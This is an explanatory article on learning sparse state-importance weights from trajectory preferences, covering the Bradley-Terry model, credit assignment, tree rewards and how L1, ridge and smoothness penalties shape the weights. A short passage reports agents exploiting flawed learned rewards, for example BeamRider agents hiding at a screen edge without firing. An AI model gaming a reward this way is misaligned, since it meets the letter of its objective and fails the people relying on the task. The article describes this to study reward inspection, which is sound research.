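# Learning which states matter from preferences, using sparsity penalties

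## Learning a reward from comparisons of trajectories

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains software agents, such as simulated robot controllers or video game players, on judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better. An algorithm turns the judgements into a reward function, which scores every moment of behaviour, and the agent then learns to collect as much reward as it can. Some methods also give each moment a number for how much it counted in the judgements. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, learn the rewards and these numbers together, using sparsity penalties, which push most of the numbers towards zero.

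In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds or the current screen of a game, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on states. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short stretch of a trajectory is a segment. In the standard setting, the environment also provides a reward at each step. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

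For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that isn't what people wanted. A robot could instead learn from demonstrations, but people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a very non-human shape. People can also score behaviour directly, though Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

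So they showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 such answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no reward function.

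### From a comparison to a probability

A comparison is a single bit, and a reward function is a number for every state. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. Write A and B for two segments, and R(A) and R(B) for their returns under some candidate reward function. The model gives the probability that the judge prefers A as

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

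The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting then means choosing rewards that make the recorded answers probable. Let c be 1 if the judge preferred A and 0 if the judge preferred B. The cross-entropy loss for that comparison is

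−[c · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − c) · log(1 − P(A ≻ B))],

and the algorithm minimises the total over all comparisons. If the candidate rewards put A ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the judge agrees and 1.31 when the judge disagrees. Christiano and colleagues record a tie as half a vote for each segment. They also assume that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people go on making slips however obvious the right answer is.

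The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every state therefore changes nothing when the segments have equal length, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards to a mean of zero before training on them. Each return is a sum, so the order of events doesn't affect it either, and the model assumes the judge is indifferent to when things happen within a segment.

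The Bradley-Terry model is a contested assumption about people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call it standard but warn that it can be limiting. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) replaces the summed reward with regret, the shortfall from optimal behaviour.

### A weight on a feature is not a weight on a state

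Christiano and colleagues compute each reward with a neural network. An older and more transparent approach describes every state by a short list of features. For a driving task, Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use four hand-written ones: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding collisions. Call this list φ(s), the representation of the state s. The reward is a weighted combination of the features,

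r(s) = θᵀφ(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …,

where θ is the reward vector, with one weight per feature. Summing over the steps gives the features of the whole trajectory, Φ = Σ φ(s), and the return is θᵀΦ. Only θ has to come from the comparisons. Four numbers are far easier to learn than a reward for every possible state, but the result can be no better than the feature list. When Katz and colleagues added one feature learned by a neural network to their four, predictions of held-out choices improved for 14 of 15 participants, by between 2% and 21%.

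θ weights features, but it is easily confused with a measure of which moments matter, partly because both are called "weights" and "importance" (Katz and colleagues write their feature weights as w, which elsewhere stands for state weights). Suppose a driving state has two features, progress of 0.5 and a collision value of 1, and θ is (1, −4). The reward is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5. Changing the −4 to −2 halves the collision penalty in every state of every trajectory. A state weight w(s) instead multiplies all the features of one state. Setting it to 0 removes that state's progress and collision from the return but leaves the collision penalty in other states unchanged.

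Linear trajectory features give every state a weight of 1 in the sum Φ. Zhang and Kashima replace that with a learned weight w(s).

### One label, many explanations

We want state weights because of the credit assignment problem, which is working out which steps of a trajectory account for a judgement on the whole. Suppose a judge compares two three-step segments, A and B, and prefers A. Here are four ways to assign rewards to the steps.

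| Explanation | Rewards in A | Rewards in B | R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good moment in A | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| One bad moment in B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | 2 |
| Credit spread evenly | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ | 2 |
| Large rewards that cancel | 5, −4, 1 | 3, −3, 0 | 2 |

All four give the judge's answer a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, so we can't use the label to choose between them. It gives information about only one combination of the six unknown rewards.

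More labels help when they recombine the same states. For example, comparing A with a segment that differs only in the last step would isolate the last step. Exact repeats are rare in a game or a robot simulation, so labels on one comparison help with another only because similar states have similar representations. Where that link is weak, training is biased toward spreading the reward evenly. The gradient of the loss is the same for every step of the preferred segment, so if the six rewards are free parameters that start at zero, gradient descent reaches the evenly spread row of the table, regardless of the judge's reasons.

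Some methods deliberately spread credit evenly across the steps of a trajectory. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, divide the state-action pairs into regions and learn one reward per region. They first estimate a score for each whole trajectory, then credit every step with an equal share of it. They argue that nobody can know beforehand which steps were responsible, and that equal shares are the weakest assumption. A region therefore gets a high reward if good trajectories spend a lot of time in it. This is reasonable on average, but it also gives undue credit to harmless regions that good trajectories happen to pass through.

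Shorter segments make credit assignment easier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which compares full trajectories, attributes the noise in some of its results to credit assignment and notes that shorter segments would help. A one-step segment would remove the problem, since there is only one step to credit. But Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on their robotics tasks and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and in Atari games judges often found them easier to compare because they carry more context. A segment has to be long enough for a judge to understand what is happening, but each added step is another that could explain the judge's preference.

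### The assumption that few states matter

Zhang and Kashima address this by assuming that in a long sequence "only a few states are critical to preferences". Their example is BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemy spacecraft. States with an enemy on screen are critical, while states in which the ship flies through open space are not. If the assumption is right, the first two rows of the table above are more plausible than the other two.

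This argument is based on the task, whereas Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) base theirs on how people judge in *Preference Transformer*, a related method that also learns importance weights. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they write that people are "highly sensitive to remarkable moments". They also point to an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty.

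Kahneman's evidence concerns how people remember episodes. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports the best-known experiment, in which 32 male students each went through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but they then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. A seven-minute gap followed each trial. The experimenters then asked the students which trial they wanted to repeat.

 

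Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, which contained all the pain of the short one and more. Students were more likely to choose it if their discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds; 17 of those 21 did, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the moment-by-moment discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. Adding up the pain at each moment can't explain this preference, because extra pain can only make the total worse. It can be explained by averaging the pain at the worst and final moments, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

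*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) studies a task closer to judging clips. In it, 32 students watched pleasant and unpleasant films without a plot, some in a short version and others in a version three times as long. Length had little effect on their overall ratings. The paper favours a model in which most moments get zero weight and a few "snapshots" get larger weights, which is very close to the sparsity assumption.

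These findings are still far from showing how people judge robot and game clips. The students rated their own pleasure or discomfort, whereas a judge of clips rates how well somebody else is doing something. Kahneman and colleagues do describe studies in which observers rated another person's discomfort and the worst and final moments again dominated, but those observers were not rating competence. The pleasant films were also much longer, averaging 36.5 seconds in the short version and 110.5 in the long one, while the clips that Christiano and colleagues used lasted one or two seconds. Finally, whether a moment is the peak or the end depends on the rest of its episode, so the rule doesn't support a weight that depends on the state alone.

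Duration neglect, the most striking part of the evidence, has little bearing on comparisons between segments of equal length, because a sum and an average then rank the segments identically. Evidence that a few moments predict judgements better than the average of all moments would be relevant. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a strong correlation of 0.58 between peak-and-end scores and overall evaluations, but the plain average did about as well. The average may do even better for calmer episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study across three national samples in which the duration-weighted average best predicted how people rated a day. Watching a simulated robot walk is presumably closer to an ordinary day than to holding a hand in cold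 water. The psychology makes the few-states assumption a reasonable hypothesis, but evidence that it holds in a particular task has to come from that task.

### Building the assumption into the fit

The usual way to impose such an assumption is penalised fitting. The algorithm minimises

loss + λ × penalty,

where the loss measures how badly the model fits the comparisons, the penalty measures how far the solution departs from what the designer expects, and the strength λ sets the exchange rate between them. At λ = 0 the data decide alone. As λ grows, the algorithm accepts a worse fit in return for a smaller penalty.

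An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the penalised quantities, and an L2, or ridge, penalty to the sum of their squares. Christiano and colleagues use an L2 penalty as a routine guard against overfitting, and tune its strength to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons.

Which weights are penalized matters as much as the form of the penalty. In one of their two fitting procedures, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cap the sum of the absolute values of the feature weights θ, which leaves every state counting in full. Zhang and Kashima apply their L1 penalty to the state weights, so a state's weight stays far from zero only if that improves the fit to the judges' answers.

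## A trajectory as a weighted sum of its states

Zhang and Kashima's model has three learned parts: an encoder, a weighting network and the reward vector θ. The encoder is a neural network that turns each state s into φ(s), a vector of d numbers. Training determines what these numbers stand for, unlike the driving features in the earlier example, which somebody named and wrote by hand. For game screens, the encoder starts with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. For joint angles and speeds, a few fully connected layers are enough.

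The weighting network is a second, smaller part. Its input is φ(s), not the raw state, and its output is one number, w(s). Two states with the same representation therefore always get the same weight. The weight can be positive or negative, and the weights in a segment don't have to add up to anything in particular. The vector for a whole segment A is the weighted sum

Φ(A) = Σ w(s)φ(s),

taken over the states in A, and its return is R(A) = θᵀΦ(A). The difference R(A) − R(B) then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the encoder, the weighting network and θ together, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss plus the penalties on w(s).

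Zhang and Kashima leave actions out of these equations because the true reward in many tasks depends only on the state, and they consider actions straightforward to add. They also work offline, from a fixed collection of trajectories and comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge clips during training because the agent kept producing new ones. With a fixed collection, researchers can gather all the judgments before training, for instance by crowdsourcing.

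### The reward of one state

Since the segment vector is a sum, its inner product with θ splits into one term per state:

R(A) = θᵀ Σ w(s)φ(s) = Σ w(s)θᵀφ(s).

The reward of a single state is therefore

R(s) = w(s)θᵀφ(s).

The factor θᵀφ(s) is the reward the state would contribute at a weight of 1. An example with three states uses two-dimensional representations and θ = (1, −1).

| State | φ(s) | θᵀφ(s) | w(s) | R(s) |
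|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| s2 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| s3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let A be the segment (s1, s2, s3) and B the segment (s2, s2, s3). Then Φ(A) = 0.9·(3, 1) + 0.1·(1, 2) + 0·(1, 0) = (2.8, 1.1), and the return of A is 2.8 − 1.1 = 1.7. Similarly, Φ(B) = (0.2, 0.4), and the return of B is −0.2. The difference is 1.9, so the model predicts that A is preferred with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)) = 0.87.

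If every weight were 1, the returns would be 2 and −1, and the probability would be 0.95. The loss when the judge picks A would then be 0.05 instead of 0.14. The smaller weights fit this choice slightly worse, and only a penalty on the weights could make them the better solution.

The sign of a weight doesn't show whether a state is good or bad. A weight of −0.9 on a state with θᵀφ(s) = −2 gives a reward of 1.8, the same as s1's. Zhang and Kashima therefore measure a state's importance by the absolute value of w(s).

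### Still a sum of ordinary state rewards

In the example, the reward for s2 is −0.1 in the middle of A and at the first two steps of B. It would be the same in any other segment, because φ(s) depends only on s, and w(s) depends only on φ(s). So the model adds up ordinary state rewards, as the standard model does, and the weighted sum is a particular way of building the reward network.

The weighted model can also express any reward function r(s) if the encoder outputs r(s) as its first coordinate, θ is (1, 0, …, 0), and every weight is 1. With a flexible enough encoder, the two models can therefore express the same rewards and predict the same probability for every comparison, so no set of judges' answers could show that one is right and the other wrong. The answers also can't determine how a reward splits into its factors. A reward of 1.8, for example, could be 0.9 × 2, 1 × 1.8, or 0.09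 × 20.

Writing a trajectory as a weighted sum of its states gives the penalties something to act on, and any preference for a few important states has to come from those penalties. The equations themselves don't assume that people judge by attending to some moments and ignoring others, although the phrase "a weighted sum of states" suggests this.

Kim and colleagues change the theory of preference because their weight for a step depends on the whole segment, so the same state can count heavily in one segment and hardly at all in another. They note that their model reduces to the standard one when the reward depends only on the current state and action and every weight is 1. The second condition can be relaxed to let each weight depend on its own state and action, because the product of weight and reward is then another reward for that state and action. Zhang and Kashima's weights meet this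 looser condition.

This lets any standard reinforcement learning algorithm maximise R(s) without modification. The agent trains on the product and doesn't need the weight separately. However, the model can't represent a judge who forgives a stumble if the robot recovers but penalises it if the robot falls, unless the stumbling state already shows which will happen.

### Choosing states to explain a reward

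Zhang and Kashima use the weights to help explain learned rewards, even if the weights add nothing to what the reward function can express. They point out that a neural network reward is a black box, and that the usual tools for explaining it work on particular samples. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of one image that most affect the network's output, but somebody has to choose the image. In a maze, a state picked at random probably lies on the way to a dead end, so explaining its reward reveals little about what the network has learned about reaching the goal.

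A developer can inspect the states with the largest absolute weights directly or pass them to a saliency method. Zhang and Kashima expect this to help users trust an agent and to help developers trace unintended behaviour to a faulty reward. They also cite the European Commission's April 2021 proposal to require transparency from high-risk AI systems.

Researchers had already studied how to select important states for policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Amir and Amir that uses the agent's estimates of each action's value to find important states, then shows each one with the states before and after it. Such a method needs a trained agent, whereas the state weights are learned during reward learning, so a developer can inspect them before training any agent on the reward.

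The selected states show a person where to look but don't provide a rule. The encoder and weighting network remain opaque, so the person still has to guess what the high-weight states have in common.

### Rewards in the form of a tree

Bewley and Lecue get an explicit rule by restricting φ. The vector φ(s, a) has a 1 for the region that contains the state-action pair and zeros everywhere else. A binary tree defines the regions, and each branch point compares one number with a threshold. In their example, the state and the action are each a single number between 0 and 1. A state below 0.5 gets a reward of −1. For all other states, the reward is 1 if the action is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise.

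Adding up these vectors over a trajectory counts the steps spent in each region. A trajectory with three steps in the region worth −1, five in the one worth 0 and two in the one worth 1 has a return of −3 + 0 + 2 = −1. In the notation above, Bewley and Lecue set every w to 1, and θ contains one reward per region. Their φ is readable, whereas Zhang and Kashima use an opaque φ and let the weights vary.

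The algorithm grows the tree by repeated splitting, each time choosing the threshold that best separates the steps of high-scoring trajectories from those of low-scoring ones. It then prunes the tree, using a loss that includes a fixed penalty for every region. This penalty also encourages a kind of sparsity, but in the number of rules rather than the number of states that matter.

A readable rule can help people find faults in a learned reward. Bewley and Lecue asked 62 people to compare recorded trajectories from four simulated tasks. The learned rewards produced good agents for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not for crossing a maze or driving a car to a goal. The tree for the driving task had eight regions, two of which penalised the car for straying more than about 1.7 units to either side of its starting line. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful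 drives in the data had gone straight ahead, and the fit rewarded staying in that corridor, which was only correlated with success. A set of highlighted states might have led a reader to suspect this, but the faulty rule and its thresholds can be read directly from the tree.

Zhang and Kashima object that tree-structured rewards don't scale to complex high-dimensional tasks. The objection is strong for images. A standard Atari input contains 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 × 84 pixels), and no threshold on a single pixel separates an approaching enemy from open space.

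The objection is too strong when somebody has already written good features. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) tested an improved version on three simulated aircraft-handling tasks, using features such as altitude and distance to another jet, and 1,000 simulated comparisons. Trees with around 20 regions were enough. On a scale where 0% matches an agent trained on the true reward and 100% matches random behaviour, the median shortfall was 12%, 4% and 5% on the three tasks. Neural networks still did somewhat better overall.

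In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) applied decision trees to images by replacing each threshold with a small learned network that takes in the whole image. Their results were mixed on BeamRider, the game in Zhang and Kashima's example. After dropping the top and bottom quarters of scores, agents trained on the best tree averaged about 95, compared with 255 for agents trained on a neural network reward.

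Inspecting the tree exposed a mistake before any agent had trained on it. The tree gave no reward to states in which an enemy had just blown up, apparently because it did not distinguish the yellow flash of the explosion from the one caused by losing a life. Agents trained on the tree later hid at one edge of the screen without firing. Agents trained on the neural network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown had no way to predict this in that case.

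To find out what each branching point had learned, they sorted the states by how strongly it sent them left or right and looked at the two extremes. So when the states are images, explaining even a tree requires well-chosen examples, which again raises Zhang and Kashima's question of which samples to show.

### Four meanings of importance

Zhang and Kashima call the absolute value of w(s) the importance of state s. "Importance" can refer to at least four different quantities, and a state can rank high on one and low on another.

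| Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Size of the weight | Absolute value of w(s) |
| Size of the reward | Absolute value of R(s) |
| Effect on the judge's choice | Change in the answer when the state is missing or different |
| Necessity for the task | Drop in performance when an agent acts badly in the state, or never learns what to do there |

A state's reward is its weight times θᵀφ(s). A fourth state with a weight of 0.9 and θᵀφ(s) = 0 would have the same weight as s1, but its reward would be zero and deleting it would not change any return. Zhang and Kashima write that a larger absolute weight makes a state more important for both the segment vector and the return, but this is not true for the return whenever θᵀφ(s) is close to zero.

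A state's effect on a choice also depends on the other segment. Both A and B contain s3, so giving it a reward of 5 would raise both returns by 5 and leave the probability at 0.87. Removing s1's contribution from A lowers the probability to 0.52, and removing s2's raises it to 0.88.

These effects are on the model's prediction. To measure the effect on a person, a researcher would have to edit the clip and ask the person again. Zhang and Kashima couldn't do this because they had no human judges and generated all their labels by putting each task's true rewards into the Bradley-Terry model. This simulated judge adds up every reward in the segment with equal weight. A state therefore matters only through its true reward, and the states that matter are few only if the task rewards few states.

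Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, also try to identify which parts of a behaviour contributed most to a preference. They approximate this with a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment changes. This approximation is again a substitute for the judge's reasons and may not match them.

Whether a state is necessary for a task depends on how an agent must act, not on what judges prefer. Zhang and Kashima reject defining important states as those frequent in the data, because the states that decide success, such as the goal of a maze, may be rare. For their evaluation, they instead call a state important if it is essential to expert demonstrations. They delete the highest-ranked states from the demonstrations, train an agent by behavioural cloning (copying the recorded actions), and measure how much worse it performs.

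*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) measures more directly how much a moment matters. It defines the "true criticality" of a moment as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for a given number of steps. In the video game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but can lose a point when it is close. Computing true criticality requires many simulated continuations from the same moment, so the paper also uses a proxy that takes less computation, based on how strongly the agent favours its best action over its worst. It uses this proxy to estimate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can probably take before its loss exceeds a set tolerance.

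In BeamRider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. This supports the idea that only a few moments are necessary for the task, but it doesn't show whether only a few matter to somebody comparing two clips of the game.

The gap in value between the best and worst action is a common proxy for a state's importance, but it has known faults. Grushin and colleagues warn that it can be high at harmless moments and low at dangerous ones. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) adds that the gap can be large even when several actions are about equally good and only a quite bad choice would hurt the agent.

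Zhang and Kashima move between these meanings. They assume that few states are critical to preferences, and they read importance from the size of the weight, but their deletion test measures whether a state is necessary for the task. A weight could match a judge's reasons perfectly and still do badly in that test. In a maze, for example, reaching the goal might decide almost every comparison, so the goal state would deserve a large weight. But deleting it from the demonstrations would hardly hurt an agent that copies them, because the agent has nothing left to decide once it reaches the goal.

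## How the L1, ridge and smoothness penalties act on the weights

The full objective that Zhang and Kashima minimise is

L = L_ce + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

L_ce is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the M comparisons. The other two terms depend only on the state weights:

L₁ = (1/M) Σ |w(s)|

L₂ = (1/M) Σ (w(sₜ) − w(sₜ₊₁))²

For each comparison, the sum in L₁ covers every state in both segments, and the sum in L₂ covers every pair of consecutive states within a segment. The strengths λ₁ and λ₂ start small and grow during training. Zhang and Kashima choose the final values from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, using 10% of the comparisons as a validation set.

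The name L₂ is misleading because L2 usually means the ridge penalty, which penalises squared weights, while Zhang and Kashima's L₂ penalises squared differences between neighbouring weights. From here on, their L₂ is called the smoothness penalty. The ridge and smoothness penalties can rank the same sets of weights in opposite orders, as some five-state segments show.

| Weights | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (ridge) | Sum of squared differences (smoothness) |
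|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The smoothness penalty is zero whenever all the weights are equal, even if they all equal 1,000. It doesn't penalize weights for being large, so any sparsity in the weights has to come from the L1 penalty.

Both penalties sum over the states in a segment, so their size depends on segment length. Zhang and Kashima use segments of 60 states. If every weight were 1, L₁ would be 120, and λ₁L₁ would range from 0.12 to 12 depending on the strength λ₁. For scale, a model that gives every comparison a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Doubling the segment length would double the penalty for the same weights without adding labels, so a strength tuned for one length doesn't carry over to another.

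### Soft thresholding and ridge shrinkage

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see on a single weight with a simple loss, ½(w − z)². Here z is the value of w that fits the data best when there is no penalty. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization*, work through this case for the L1 penalty, where the algorithm minimises

½(w − z)² + λ|w|.

When w is positive, |w| is just w, and the slope of the total cost is w − z + λ. The slope is zero at w = z − λ, which is a valid solution only if z is greater than λ. When w is negative, the same steps give w = z + λ, valid only if z is less than −λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, neither solution is valid. The cost then rises in both directions from zero, and the minimum is at exactly w = 0. A single formula covers all the cases:

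w = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It moves every value towards zero by λ and stops at zero.

For the ridge penalty, the algorithm minimises ½(w − z)² + (λ/2)w². The slope is w − z + λw, which is zero at

w = z / (1 + λ).

The ridge penalty therefore divides every value by the same number. With a strength of 0.5, the two rules treat four weights as follows.

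| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit, z | 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| L1 penalty | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge penalty | 2 | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.07 |

The difference comes from the slope of the penalty near zero. For the second weight, where z = 0.4, moving w from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.08 to 0.045, a gain of 0.035. The L1 penalty for that move is 0.05, which is more than the gain. The ridge penalty is only 0.0025, because the square of a small number is tiny. The ridge penalty adds so little near zero that any weight that improves the fit even slightly ends up different from zero.

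Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the lasso, which is linear regression with a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. He uses a picture with two coefficients to explain why the lasso can set some of them to exactly zero. The pairs of coefficients within the lasso's limit form a square standing on one corner, while a limit on the sum of squares gives a disc. Pairs with equal loss form ellipses around the best unpenalised fit. An ellipse that grows until it meets the square will often touch it at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. It would touch the disc at such a point only by coincidence, because a disc has no corners. Limiting the sum of absolute values leads to the same solutions as penalising it, since each limit corresponds to some penalty strength λ.

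### The same rule for a preference loss

The argument about slopes for squared error also applies to cross-entropy. A weight stays at zero if moving it away from zero lowers the loss more slowly than it raises the penalty.

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which the judge prefers A = (s1, s2, s3) to B = (s2, s2, s3), and θᵀφ(s) is 2, −1 and 1 for s1, s2 and s3. We hold θ and the representations fixed, treat the three state weights as free numbers, and assume this is the only comparison. If P is the predicted probability that the judge prefers A, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − P as R(A) − R(B) increases.

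| State | Loss falls at a rate of | Penalty rises at a rate of |
|---|---|---|
| s1, once in A | 2(1 − P) | λ₁ |
| s2, once in A and twice in B | 1 − P | 3λ₁ |
| s3, once in each | 0 | 2λ₁ |

With λ₁ = 0.26, the solution is w = (0.95, 0, 0). The difference in returns is then 1.9 and P is 0.87. At this point, increasing the weight on s1 would reduce the loss and raise the penalty at the same rate, 0.26. Increasing the weight on s2 would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.13 but raise the penalty at 0.78, so that weight stays at zero. If λ₁ were 1 or more, all three weights would be zero and P would be 0.5.

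The L1 penalty thus favours states that can separate the two segments with a small weight. The weight of s3 is zero at any positive penalty strength because its contributions to the two returns cancel. A state with θᵀφ(s) = 0 would also get a weight of zero, since it can't change any return. This removes one of the mismatches between a state's weight and its reward, at least when each weight can be set independently. In Zhang and Kashima's model, a network computes the weights, and a state can keep an unnecessary weight because similar states require one.

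The argument also requires weights that can shrink freely. If they had to be non-negative and sum to one within each segment, as attention weights do, the L1 penalty would equal one for every segment and have no effect.

### Zeros, bias and stability

L1's exact zeros make a model easier to read, but L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps. With a strength of 0.5, it lowers a best fit of 3 to 2.5, which is 17% too small. This bias is a fixed amount, so a best fit of 30 would lose under 2%. A ridge penalty of the same strength shrinks both by a third. L1 therefore shrinks large weights less than ridge does, but it sets everything below the threshold to zero. If the 0.4 in the table above belonged to a state that mattered a little to the judge, L1 would remove a real effect, while ridge would keep two-thirds of it.

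Keeping the largest weights unchanged and setting the rest to zero is less stable than soft thresholding. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and slightly different data move z from 0.49 to 0.51. Under the first rule the weight jumps from 0 to 0.51, while soft thresholding moves it from 0 to 0.01. Tibshirani presents the lasso as a compromise between subset selection, which gives readable models that can change a lot with small changes in the data, and ridge regression, which is stable but keeps every predictor.

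The set of non-zero weights can still be uncertain. Tibshirani used the lasso to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen from eight variables in men about to have prostate surgery. The lasso kept three variables: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then repeated the fit on 200 resampled versions of the data. For prostate weight, the interval containing the central 90% of the estimates included zero. Its selection was therefore much less secure than that of the other two, which could not be seen from the original fit alone. State weights could be checked the same way, by training on resampled comparisons and counting how often each state ranks near the top.

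Selection with an L1 penalty is least stable when predictors are correlated. Suppose two predictors are always equal, and the best fit requires their coefficients to add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) all have an L1 penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't determine which pair is chosen. Their sums of squares are 4, 2 and 2.5, so a ridge penalty selects (1, 1).

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, combine the L1 and ridge penalties. Their motivating case is gene data, with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 samples. Genes in the same biological pathway tend to vary together, and the lasso, which uses only the L1 penalty, tends to pick one of them more or less arbitrarily. It also can't select more genes than there are samples. The elastic net tends to keep or drop correlated genes together, and it can select any number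 of genes.

For independent weights, the elastic net first applies soft thresholding and then divides by 1 + λ₂, where λ₂ is now the strength of the ridge penalty. With both strengths at 0.5, the four weights in the example become (1.67, 0, 0, 0). The large weight has shrunk twice, which Zou and Hastie correct by multiplying the result by 1 + λ₂. This gives (2.5, 0, 0, 0), the same as L1 alone. The ridge penalty has no net effect in this example because the weights are independent.

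Zhang and Kashima do not use an elastic net, although their term "L₂" suggests one. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) use one in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*. Inverse reinforcement learning is a related problem that involves inferring a cost function from an expert's demonstration. Their cost is a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as distance to the goal and closeness to obstacles. They penalise the change in the feature weights at each iteration, so that only the weights of the most important features change.

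Mehrdad and colleagues found that adding the elastic net improved the paths of a simulated point moving among four obstacles, though some paths still hit obstacles. The best results came from combining it with a check on the size of each step. The L1 strength was only 0.000001, compared with 0.01 for the ridge part, so ridge shrinkage may account for most of the elastic net's effect. For a robot arm with 37 cost features, they dropped the elastic net and kept each weight between 0 and 1. Their penalties act on features, like the cap used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and their experiments don't show how well any penalty selects states.

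### Why the learned weights are small but rarely zero

Soft thresholding describes the exact minimum. Training a neural network by gradient steps usually gets only near a minimum, and with an L1 penalty the difference is visible.

For a free weight with z = 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.5, the exact solution is 0, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 keeps jumping over it. Starting from 0.03, the slope of the penalized loss is 0.03 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.43, so the next value is 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.43 = −0.013. The L1 penalty's slope then changes sign, and the following values are 0.048, 0.003 and −0.037. The jumps continue because the penalty's slope stays at full size right up to zero. Smaller steps would make the jumps smaller.

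The other problem, which small steps don't solve, is that w(s) is the output of a network. The same parameters produce every state's weight, so a change that brings one weight to zero also moves many others. If the last layer is linear, its output is exactly zero only for representations on the boundary between positive and negative weights, and few real states will fall exactly there.

Zhang and Kashima's results fit this account. On all 17 of their datasets, the middle half of the state weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. They take this as confirmation that L1 selects states, but a ridge penalty would also produce many small weights, so the range alone doesn't establish that L1 selected states.

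One way to get exact zeros is a proximal step, which takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies soft thresholding, with the step size times λ as the threshold. In the example above, the gradient step takes the weight from 0.03 to 0.037. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the new weight is exactly 0. Friedman and colleagues use an update of this form for the lasso, correcting one coefficient at a time and then soft-thresholding it.

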